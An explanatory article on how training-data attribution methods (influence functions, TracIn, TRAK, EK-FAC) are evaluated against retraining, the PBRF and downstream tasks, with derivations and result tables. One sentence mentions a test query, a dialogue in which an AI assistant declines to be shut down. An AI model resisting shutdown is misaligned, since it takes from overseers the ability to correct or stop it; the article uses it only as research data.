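# What training-data attribution methods should be evaluated on

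## What attribution scores claim and why their evaluation is disputed

Training-data attribution scores training examples by how much they contributed to something a trained model does, such as giving a particular answer. People who build models use it to look for the cause of an error, search for wrong labels or poisoned data, choose data for the next model, or trace where a model picked up a statement. Several families of methods now produce such scores, but researchers have not settled on a test for deciding which methods to trust.

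*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) contains a small example of a good attribution. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which of them would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, leaving four, three of them readmitted. The model's predictions were then wrong for many children in the test set. Attribution scores for one of these children revealed the cause, because the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients. The cause was not apparent from the learned weights, where 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a child.

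Koh and Liang could recognise that answer as right because they had planted the fault themselves. In most uses nobody knows the answer beforehand.

The query is the input, or the input paired with an output, on which the model is being studied. The measured behaviour is a number computed from the model on that query, such as a loss or a logit (the raw score for a class before conversion to a probability). *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a query and a training set and returns one real number per training example. A method's target is the quantity that this number should estimate. The criterion is the test someone uses to rank methods, and it may have little to do with any method's target.

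### Leave-one-out retraining

The plainest reading of "made the model give this answer" is counterfactual, meaning that the model would have behaved differently without the example. Leave-one-out retraining tests this by removing one example, training again, and recording how the measured behaviour changes. Scoring every example in a training set of $n$ examples takes $n$ further training runs, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) calls prohibitive for large datasets. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has about 1.2 million training images, so scoring all of them would take about 1.2 million runs.

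One objection to measuring an example's influence by deleting it is the amount of compute required. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) raises another, which would hold even if compute were unlimited. If the training set holds several near-copies of an example, deleting one probably changes nothing because the others remain. Each copy therefore scores close to zero, although together they are influential. Whether those low scores are correct or a defect depends on what the user wanted to know.

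### The influence function

The influence function estimates the leave-one-out change without any retraining. It comes from robust statistics, where Hampel, Cook and others developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ at parameters $\theta$, and $J(\theta)$ for the average loss over the $n$ training examples. Training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise $J$. Now take a small weight $\epsilon$ off one example:

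$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)-\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

At $\epsilon=0$ this gives back $\hat\theta$, and at $\epsilon=1/n$ the example has gone altogether. The derivation follows the optimum as $\epsilon$ moves away from zero. At a minimum the gradient vanishes, so

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))-\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon=0$ gives

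$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The last step extends this slope in a straight line to $\epsilon=1/n$ and applies the chain rule to the measured behaviour $f$:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

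The score is thus the query's gradient times the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient. If $f$ is the loss on the query, a positive score means deleting the example would raise that loss, so the example was helping. Many papers instead increase the example's weight, which flips the sign.

Both the gradient and the inverse Hessian on the right-hand side affect the score. An example that the model fits badly has a large gradient, so outliers can score very high. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples by making the predicted parameter change larger in directions where the loss on those examples rises slowly. Koh and Liang tested the Hessian's effect on a classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image with the query's label appeared helpful and every other image harmful, but when they included it, many images with the query's label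 turned out to be harmful.

The Hessian of a large network is too big to store or invert, because it has a row and a column for every parameter. Koh and Liang instead approximated the product $H^{-1}\nabla f$ once per query. Each training example's score then requires only one dot product between that vector and the example's gradient.

Self-influence is an example $z$'s attribution score for the model's loss on $z$ itself, so it needs no separate query. It estimates how much worse the model would do on $z$ if it had never trained on $z$. A high value marks an example that the model could not have predicted from the rest of the data, such as an outlier or a mislabelled example.

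### What the derivation assumes

The average loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction like a bowl; otherwise $H$ may have no inverse. Strong convexity also guarantees a single minimum, so "the parameters after retraining" means the same point wherever training began. Training must have reached that minimum, or the gradient is not zero and the derivation fails at its second line. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets all of these conditions when trained to convergence.

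Neural networks violate all of these assumptions. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) describes the consequences. A network with more parameters than training examples has many optima, and the one that training reaches depends on the initial parameters. Retraining from a new random initialization can therefore end far from the original model for reasons unrelated to the removed example, while the formula describes only a small change from the trained parameters. Developers also stop training early to save compute or avoid overfitting, so training again changes the model partly because it continues for longer. The Hessian of a partly trained network may also have zero or negative eigenvalues, which makes its inverse undefined or meaningless.

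The usual repair is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant large enough to make the matrix invertible. In a direction where the loss has curvature $c$, the inverse now multiplies by $1/(c+\lambda)$ instead of $1/c$, so nearly flat directions no longer produce enormous steps. Bae and colleagues point out that this amounts to adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ to the objective. The damped formula therefore estimates where the parameters would go if this penalty held them near their present values, which differs from where retraining would take them. The size of $\lambda$ affects accuracy, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that $\lambda$ is hard to tune without a clear ground truth. Many implementations also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a closely related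 matrix that has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses.

### Other scores in use

Most rivals of the influence function change one of its ingredients. Some leave the gradients out entirely.

- Gradient similarity compares the query's gradient with the example's gradient directly, by dot product (Grad-Dot) or by cosine (Grad-Cos), with no Hessian between them. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats a known weakness of raw gradients: outliers with very large ones get too much credit, a fault that the cosine reduces because it ignores length.
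- TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, adds up such dot products over the course of training, each multiplied by the learning rate at that point. In practice it uses a handful of saved checkpoints.
- TRAK, from Park and colleagues, treats the network as a linear model in its gradients, compresses those gradients by random projection, and applies a leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. It averages over several models trained on random parts of the data and shrinks small scores to zero.
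- EK-FAC is a way of computing the influence function in large networks. It approximates the curvature of each layer by a product of two much smaller matrices and then corrects the eigenvalues.
- Representation similarity compares the internal activations that the model produces for the query with those it produces for the example.
- BM25 is a ranking formula from text search. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query, with more weight for rare words and a correction for length, and it makes no use of the model, which is why it serves as a baseline.

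These scores measure different things. The influence function estimates the effect of changing the training set. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that TracIn instead keeps the training set fixed and follows the parameters during training. In TracIn's ideal form, with one example per training step, the scores of all examples add up to the fall in the query's loss over training. An example with many near-copies can receive a substantial share of that total even though its leave-one-out effect is zero, and both figures are correct. BM25 scores have no counterfactual meaning. Measuring every method's error against one target therefore favours the methods built to estimate that target.

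### The tests up to 2022

Koh and Liang tested influence functions in two ways, both of which later evaluations adopted. The first was to compare the functions' predictions with the results of retraining. They trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images from MNIST, a ten-class set of handwritten digits, picked a misclassified test image, and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, as they should where the assumptions hold. They repeated the test on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. The network had not converged, so they damped the Hessian with $\lambda=0.01$. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 across the 100 most influential images.

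That figure was good, but it came from one very small network, which Koh and Liang retrained by continuing from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps rather than starting from scratch. Retraining this way keeps the parameters near the original solution, where a local formula is more likely to be accurate.

In their second test, they flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails in a spam dataset, ranked the emails by self-influence, and simulated a person checking the list from the top and correcting any wrong labels. This found the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first or checking in random order. The model was again a logistic regression.

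In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether the agreement with retraining holds in larger networks. They began with a network small enough for the exact Hessian, trained on the Iris data, a classic table of flower measurements. For the test point with the highest loss, they compared influence estimates with retraining by Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the correlation was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping, and the correlation fell to 0.508. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth lowered it too, as the curvature of the loss grew. Since these estimates used the exact Hessian, a poor approximation of the inverse cannot explain the decline.

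They then tested standard image networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with median loss, then retrained without each of the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, one at a time. The Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay were as follows.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
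|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | not run | not run |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The small network comes close to Koh and Liang's result, and agreement weakens as networks get deeper. But the results are less uniform than the word "fragile" suggests, and several CIFAR-10 correlations are reasonably high. Weight decay, which was so important on Iris, did not help everywhere. On CIFAR-10, the high-loss correlation for ResNet18 was 0.69 without it and 0.42 with it. Each cell is also based on a single test image and 40 training images, and in the small MNIST network the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

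The ImageNet results were the worst and the most doubtful. For two random test images and a ResNet50, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15. They then trained the original model for two more epochs (passes through the data) with nothing removed, and the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. Changes of that size can hide the effect of removing one image from 1.2 million. A low correlation could therefore mean that the influence estimates were bad or that the reference was useless, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of examples instead of single ones.

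The choice of statistic also drew criticism. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) returned to the earlier experiments, starting from cases where the convexity assumption holds, and examined the metrics used to validate influence functions. Deng and colleagues draw from it the point that Spearman correlation ignores scale, so estimates can be in the right order even when their sizes are badly wrong.

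With retraining in doubt as a reference, many authors instead judged influence methods by how well they recovered corrupted examples. The experimenter plants the errors, so the right answers are known, and there is no need to retrain a model for every example. Pruthi and colleagues had already tested TracIn this way in 2020. They gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images the wrong label to which a model trained on clean data assigned the highest probability, then ranked all the images by self-influence. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for a third method. The influence functions covered only the network's last layer, because the full Hessian required too much computation.

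Bae and colleagues objected that a recovery rate is too indirect to guide improvements. Someone who builds a better solver for the inverse-Hessian product needs a well-defined quantity to measure its error against, and a count of recovered labels does not provide one. Park and colleagues objected that results on such tasks depend so much on the task's details that they are hard to compare across settings. They also criticized the informal practice of checking whether the top-ranked examples look right, since two images can look alike without one having much effect on how the model treats the other.

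Four criteria have come out of this dispute:

- The first is the local response that a method approximates, which for influence functions in neural networks Bae and colleagues identified as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the parameters reached by downweighting one example while keeping the model's other predictions and its parameters close to what they were.
- Another is actual retraining, now usually on random subsets of the data, with the linear datamodeling score (LDS) of Park and colleagues measuring how well summed attribution scores predict the order of the retrained models' outputs.
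- Downstream tests go by practical use: whether the scores find mislabelled or poisoned examples, or select training data that yields a better model.
- Known-source tests check whether a method ranks highest the documents known to contain the fact or concept that the model reproduces.

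## Judging influence functions by the local response they approximate

Bae and colleagues accepted that influence functions predict retraining poorly in neural networks, and argued that the formula estimates the PBRF instead. To reach this answer, they started from leave-one-out retraining and changed one feature of the procedure at a time until they arrived at the influence estimate. They then measured how much each change added to the mismatch between the two.

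### Five sources of disagreement with retraining

Five changes separate retraining from the influence estimate. If we make them one at a time, the triangle inequality implies that the total mismatch is at most the sum of the distances between successive models.

The warm-start gap arises because cold-start retraining begins from the initial random parameters, while warm-start retraining continues from the trained parameters without the example. If the loss has a single minimum, both runs end there, but if it has many, the runs can converge to points far apart. For instance, gradient descent on a quadratic loss with many minima goes to the one nearest its starting point. The warm start is the more natural comparison for the influence function, which is itself local.

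Damping produces the proximity gap because its penalty keeps a warm-start run closer to the trained parameters. Stopping early has a similar effect on quadratic losses, so the penalised run resembles gradient descent that takes a limited number of steps after the example is removed.

The non-convergence gap is the effect of longer training on a network that had stopped short of a minimum. Bae and colleagues illustrate this with a partly trained classifier of points in a plane. Retraining without one point moves the decision boundary everywhere, while the influence estimate moves it only near that point. They treat the effect of the extra training as a nuisance and remove it by replacing the training loss with one that the current parameters already minimize.

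Linearization error arises when the true response bends as the example's weight falls, so that the influence function's straight line misses it.

The remaining error is solver error, which comes from approximating the product of the inverse curvature matrix and a gradient. Bae and colleagues used LiSSA, an algorithm that sums a long series of matrix-vector products and stops after a fixed number of terms. Stopping early also adds more damping.

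Bae and colleagues reserve the word "error" for the effects of linearization and the solver, where a more exact calculation would give a better answer to the same question. They call the effects of the warm start, the proximity penalty and non-convergence "gaps" because they are differences between correct answers to different questions. One such question is what a fresh training run would have produced without a given example, and another is how the present model would shift if that example's weight were set to zero.

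### The PBRF and a worked example

Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training stopped, $h(\theta,x_i)$ for the network's output on training input $x_i$, and $z$ for the example to be removed. The PBRF gives the parameters

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big)\;-\;\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

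with $\epsilon=1/n$ for a complete removal. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a curve lies above its tangent. If $\ell_i(y)$ is the loss on example $i$ when the network outputs $y$, and $y^s$ is its present output, then

$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s).$$

The divergence term keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to their current values. It is zero when the outputs have not changed, and it is never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. Because the tangent is subtracted, the term does not reward fitting the training labels better than the network already does. For these two losses, this is equivalent to training on the model's own predictions instead of the labels.

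The middle term removes $z$ by subtracting the loss on it, so the minimisation favours parameters that fit $z$ worse. The last term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters themselves near $\theta^s$.

At $\epsilon=0$ the solution is $\theta^s$ itself, whether or not training had converged. The gradient of the objective is therefore zero at the starting point, which is the condition that the classical derivation needs and that neural networks usually fail. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$, as before, gives

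$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s),$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. This is the damped influence formula in common use. The Gauss-Newton matrix appears here as the exact curvature of the divergence term at $\theta^s$, although practitioners had adopted it as a convenient substitute for the Hessian.

A model with one parameter illustrates the differences. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model predicts the same number $\theta$ for all of them, and the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. The best fit to all four is their mean, 4. Refitting without the 10 gives 2.

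The average loss has curvature 1, and the gradient of the loss on the 10 is $4-10=-6$. With damping $\lambda=1$ and $\epsilon=1/4$, the influence estimate is

$$4+\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{-6}{1+1}=3.25.$$

For the PBRF, the divergence of half the squared error is $\tfrac12(\theta-4)^2$ for every data point, so the objective is

$$\tfrac12(\theta-4)^2-\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12(\theta-10)^2+\tfrac12(\theta-4)^2.$$

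Setting its derivative to zero gives $2(\theta-4)=\tfrac14(\theta-10)$, so $\theta\approx3.14$. The influence estimate differs from the retrained value by 1.25 but from the PBRF by only 0.11.

The loss here is convex, the model had converged and the inverse is exact, so three of the five parts are zero. The proximity gap accounts for 1.14 of the 1.25, and linearization error accounts for the other 0.11. Removing the 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature of the average loss, which the linear approximation does not include.

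Changing the damping $\lambda$ changes both the PBRF and the influence estimate. Without damping, the PBRF equals the retrained value of 2 and the influence estimate is 2.5. With $\lambda=9$, both are about 3.85 and differ by less than 0.004, but they are about 1.85 above the retrained value. Heavy damping thus produces excellent agreement with the PBRF because it keeps both values close to where they started.

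Now suppose that training on the same four numbers stopped early, at 3. Further training without the 10 moves the fit to 2, a change of −1, whereas further training on all four numbers would have moved it to 4. The change of −1 combines +1 from longer training and −2 from removing the 10, so comparing the fits before and after shows only half the effect of the removal. The PBRF without damping moves the fit from 3 to about 0.67, a change of −2.33, which is close to the effect of the removal alone.

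### What Bae and colleagues measured

For each combination of model and dataset, Bae and colleagues trained a base network on all the data and then deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. For each deletion they ran every procedure in the chain. The cold-start run started from the base network's initial parameters, followed the same batch order for the length of the base training, and then continued for half as many epochs again. This is a lenient form of retraining because it excludes most of the variation that a new random seed would add. The runs from the trained parameters lasted half as many epochs as the base training.

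They measured each part of the mismatch as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. Output scale differs between tasks, so the figures below can be compared only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
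| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In logistic regression, the influence estimate matches retraining. In the neural networks, the gaps make up nearly all of the mismatch between the two. The transformer is a small, two-layer language model trained for 10 epochs on English text from the Penn Treebank. Its largest component is the non-convergence gap, which is consistent with Bae and colleagues stopping training early because the model overfitted after a few epochs. Linearization and solver errors contribute about 5% of the sum, a far larger share than in any of the image networks, so the gaps explain the mismatch least fully for the kind of model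 on which people now most want to use attribution.

Bae and colleagues also compared predicted changes in test loss with the changes that each procedure produced. Each cell in the table gives the Pearson correlation, which reflects the sizes of the changes, followed by the Spearman correlation, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

| Influence estimates compared with | Two-hidden-layer network (MLP) | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
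|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBRF | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| Warm-start retraining | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| Cold-start retraining | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

The contrast between the PBRF and cold-start retraining is too large and consistent to be chance, but the individual retraining figures deserve less weight. With 20 deletions, two unrelated quantities will often show a correlation of 0.2 or more in either direction, and a few extreme points can dominate the Pearson correlation. This looks like what happened with the MLP, whose Pearson correlation for retraining is −0.55 while its Spearman correlation is 0.01. An appendix lists the same network with −0.10 instead of −0.55 for retraining and 0.91 instead of 0.99 for the PBRF, but neither change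 affects the conclusion.

Agreement with the PBRF is also imperfect. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation is 0.93 but the Spearman correlation is only 0.52, which suggests that the influence function predicted a few large effects well but misordered many of the small ones. That could be enough for a user who wants only the few most influential examples, but not for one who needs a complete ranking.

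Earlier critics had computed influence with the Hessian itself, so Bae and colleagues repeated part of their work without substituting the Gauss-Newton matrix for it. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and two small regression datasets, the influence estimates had Pearson correlations between 0.85 and 0.98 with the PBRF, but slightly negative correlations with cold-start retraining in every case.

They then varied the training of the MNIST network to see what affects each component of the error. Training for longer reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced every component. Wider networks had less linearization error. Depth made little difference, contrary to the results of Basu and colleagues. More damping lowered both the solver error and the linearization error but widened the proximity gap, the same trade-off as in the four-number example. When they removed many examples at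 once, linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew. Agreement with the PBRF on single deletions is therefore weak evidence that influence functions can predict the effect of removing a large part of the dataset.

In a further experiment, two-stage retraining, Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the same parameters, once on all the data and once without the example, and took the difference between the results. They used neither the divergence nor the penalty. In the four-number case this gives $2-4=-2$, the effect of the removal alone. The Pearson correlations with influence estimates were as follows.

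| Dataset | Warm-start retraining | Two-stage retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Two-stage retraining minimises the ordinary training loss, so its improvement over the warm start is not due to an objective designed around the influence function. Much of the apparent failure of influence functions on these datasets came from comparing a trained model with one that had trained for longer.

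### The PBRF as a test for language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses the PBRF for its intended purpose, to check whether EK-FAC, a faster alternative to LiSSA, loses accuracy. LiSSA was too slow for the paper's language models, which have up to 52 billion parameters. It solves a new system of equations for every query, often with thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. EK-FAC fits its approximation of the curvature once, after which each query needs only some matrix multiplications. Checking EK-FAC by retraining a language model with one sequence left out at a time was impractical.

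They compared EK-FAC, LiSSA and the plain dot product of gradients with the PBRF. On small regression and image datasets, they could optimise the PBRF accurately. For each of 10 test examples, they computed the correlation between each method's estimates and the PBRF over 500 random training examples. They repeated this with an 810-million-parameter language model and five queries, including a dialogue in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down. EK-FAC and LiSSA matched the PBRF better than the dot product on every task, and EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA but much faster.

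The comparison supported a practical decision, but it has limits. Grosse and colleagues warn that optimising the PBRF objective is a noisy problem, and that nobody can be sure of solving it accurately for a large model. They therefore approximated the reference for the language model by running many optimisation steps. They also made this comparison only on models of up to 810 million parameters, while the other models in their study had about 6, 22 and 52 billion. Confidence in EK-FAC for those larger models rests on its performance in smaller networks.

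### Further training as the reference

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) propose a different local reference in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They consider someone who has the training data and a finished model, perhaps downloaded from a public platform, but has neither the training algorithm nor any saved checkpoints. This person cannot find out what an example contributed during training, but can still ask how sensitive the finished model is to it.

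Their gold standard is to train the model further, with and without the example, and compare. If $\theta_{-z}(\xi)$ and $\theta_{\text{all}}(\xi)$ are the parameters after further training without $z$ and on all the data, and $\xi$ stands for random elements such as the order of the batches, the score is

$$a(z)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[f(\theta_{-z}(\xi))-f(\theta_{\text{all}}(\xi))\big].$$

The subtraction adjusts for the effect of training longer, as in two-stage retraining. The average over $\xi$ is new, and reduces the chance that a particular order of batches determines an example's score. Apart from these corrections, the procedure uses the standard loss. Wei and colleagues therefore prefer it to the PBRF, whose Bregman objective they see as tailored to bring the reference closer to influence functions.

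They also show that several attribution methods approximate this same quantity. Expanding the loss to first order around the final parameters leads to the dot product of gradients (Grad-Dot), while a second-order expansion leads to the damped influence function. Which expansion works better should depend on how long the further training lasts. In a direction where the loss is quadratic with curvature $c$, consider $t$ steps of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$. If one ignores the small share of the curvature that belongs to $z$ itself, the runs with and without $z$ end up differing by

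$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1-(1-\eta c)^t}{c}$$

times the gradient of $z$. After a single step the factor is $\eta/n$, which does not depend on the curvature, so Grad-Dot gives the right answer up to scale. As $t$ grows the factor approaches $1/(nc)$, the factor in the undamped influence function.

Wei and colleagues tested eight methods on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10, and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. For SST-2 they used the pre-trained language model BERT. They left out 50 or 100 training examples per dataset, one at a time, and averaged over 100 random seeds, which took about 1,000 GPU hours for BERT alone. They compared the scores by cosine similarity, which depends on sign and relative size but not on overall scale.

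Grad-Dot started with some of the highest similarities, but they declined as the further training continued. DataInf, a recent approximation to the influence function, behaved almost identically. Influence functions computed with LiSSA or the related conjugate gradient method held steady or improved, which fits the formula, but they never reached the early peak of the first-order methods, which surprised Wei and colleagues. EK-FAC did better than LiSSA on some datasets and worse on others. TRAK did poorly, but Wei and colleagues could run it on only one model, whereas the full method averages over several.

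Similarities were much lower for CIFAR-10 and SST-2 than for the tabular data. Part of the reason for SST-2 is that nearly all of the 50 examples had reference scores close to zero, with one or two large values at either end. Averaging over more seeds increased the similarity in every case, and 10 or 20 seeds were enough for most of the gain.

These results complicate the ranking that Grosse and colleagues found, in which the dot product of gradients came last of three methods when judged against the PBRF. It was among the best when judged against a short stretch of further training. Both references describe the neighbourhood of a trained model and adjust for incomplete training, but they allow the parameters to move in different ways. Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training to use. Too little may produce no measurable difference, while too much moves the parameters so far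 that the result no longer describes the given model.

Evidence on that limit comes from Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. They retrained BERT and a ResNet on a slightly perturbed loss and measured how far the parameters moved from those of the unperturbed run. They fixed the batch order and the random number generators so that only the perturbation could cause a difference. The distance grew exponentially with the learning rate summed over all steps so far, quickly at first and more slowly later. This was the same form as an upper bound they had proved and considered pessimistic. As training continued, influence scores predicted the changes in loss less accurately.

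This decay would occur even with a perfect solver, because the exact local slope stops being useful once a small difference has grown large. Influence functions scored more steadily in Wei and colleagues' experiments, which does not necessarily contradict this decay. Their tabular networks were small, they averaged over many runs, and they trained further at a tenth of the original learning rate, all of which may have slowed the divergence or averaged part of it away. The PBRF avoids the divergence because its penalties hold the parameters near their starting point. A close match to the PBRF therefore does not guarantee that an influence score will still hold after fine-tuning.

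### Whether agreement with the PBRF shows that a method is useful

The main objection to the PBRF is that it builds the influence function's approximations into the reference. Damping, the warm start and the replacement for the training loss all make influence estimates differ from the results of retraining, and Bae and colleagues include all three in the target. A critic can say that influence functions are almost guaranteed to match this target, and that matching it doesn't show whether the scores are useful.

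The objection that success is guaranteed is too strong. The PBRF is found by optimising the real, nonlinear network, while the influence function takes one linear step, so the two could have disagreed badly. They do disagree somewhat for LeNet and the transformer, and the disagreement grows when many examples are removed at once. Two-stage retraining has none of the features that prompted the objection, and influence estimates still matched it far better than they matched the plain warm start.

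The objection holds for damping. The evaluator chooses the damping $\lambda$ for both the method and the reference, and a larger value improves their agreement while making both less like retraining. A correlation with the PBRF therefore means little unless the evaluator reports the damping and keeps it at a level someone would choose for reasons other than improving the agreement. The PBRF is also a poor reference for evaluating methods such as TracIn and BM25, which were not designed to estimate it.

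Bae and colleagues reply that developers need a well-defined target, and their figures support this. For the ResNet-20 on MNIST, the five parts of the mismatch add up to about 13.4, of which the solver contributes 0.002. Replacing the solver with a perfect one, or with one several times worse, would make no visible difference in a comparison with retraining, but it would in a comparison with the PBRF. The choice of EK-FAC over LiSSA for language models depended on a comparison of this second kind.

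That reply justifies using the PBRF to develop algorithms, but it doesn't settle whether influence functions are useful. Bae and colleagues therefore add a second argument, that the tasks people want influence functions for seldom depend on the exact result of leave-one-out retraining. They tested this on one task, finding wrong labels. They gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a tenth of MNIST, trained an MLP, and ranked the examples by self-influence, once with the PBRF and once with the influence function. Inspecting the top 20% of the PBRF's ranking found over 80% of the bad labels, and the influence function was similarly helpful.

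The test shows that the PBRF carries useful information about individual examples. It is weaker evidence that the PBRF is needed to get that information, because the only baseline was inspecting examples in random order, which would find about 20% of the bad labels by that point. Koh and Liang had at least compared self-influence with ranking by training loss, which takes much less compute.

Wei and colleagues ran a similar check on further training. They flipped the labels of a fifth of the tested examples in three datasets and measured how well the scores separated flipped from unflipped examples, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After one epoch of further training, the result was 0.995 for SST-2, 0.758 for FICO (credit records), and 0.627 for Folktables (census records). So a local reference can separate flipped from unflipped labels almost perfectly on one dataset and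 only modestly better than chance on another.

For other purposes, the gaps are part of what the user wants to know. Someone who asks what a model would have been like if its developers had never collected a document is asking about a fresh training run, so the answer should include the warm-start gap. Wei and colleagues found almost no correlation between their gradient-based methods and retraining from scratch on the Concrete and Energy data.

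Grosse and colleagues say that they evaluated their estimates against the PBRF and did not address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they wanted to understand. They expect influence functions to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits or a global reorganisation of the network's representations. They also found that a training sequence has almost no influence on a completion unless the phrases related to the prompt come before those related to the completion. This finding describes how the trained model would respond to a small change in the sequence's weight. We cannot determine from the PBRF whether a model trained on many such sequences from the start would have learned to connect the phrases in the other order.

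## Judging by prediction of retraining results

Saying that a document caused a model's answer means that the model would have answered differently if it had not been trained on that document. The direct way to check this is to retrain the model without the document and see whether the answer changes. The PBRF cannot replace that check, because it describes small movements around the parameters that one training run happened to reach.

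*The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), a study of image-generating diffusion models, treats attribution as a prediction task. Good scores should let a user predict the output of a model trained on any subset of the data. A method is better the more closely its predictions match the outputs of models actually trained on those subsets.

Retraining results don't depend on the approximations inside any particular attribution method. Ordinary training doesn't use damping, for instance, so the test doesn't reward excessive damping. The same retrained models can test influence functions, TracIn and BM25, since each method assigns each training example a score. Park and colleagues add that, unlike a search for mislabelled examples, the test does not depend on a particular task.

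### From single examples to groups

Early evaluations removed one example at a time, but in a large dataset the effect of one example is usually too small to measure, as Basu and colleagues' ImageNet experiment suggested. Removing a large part of the data produces a measurable change.

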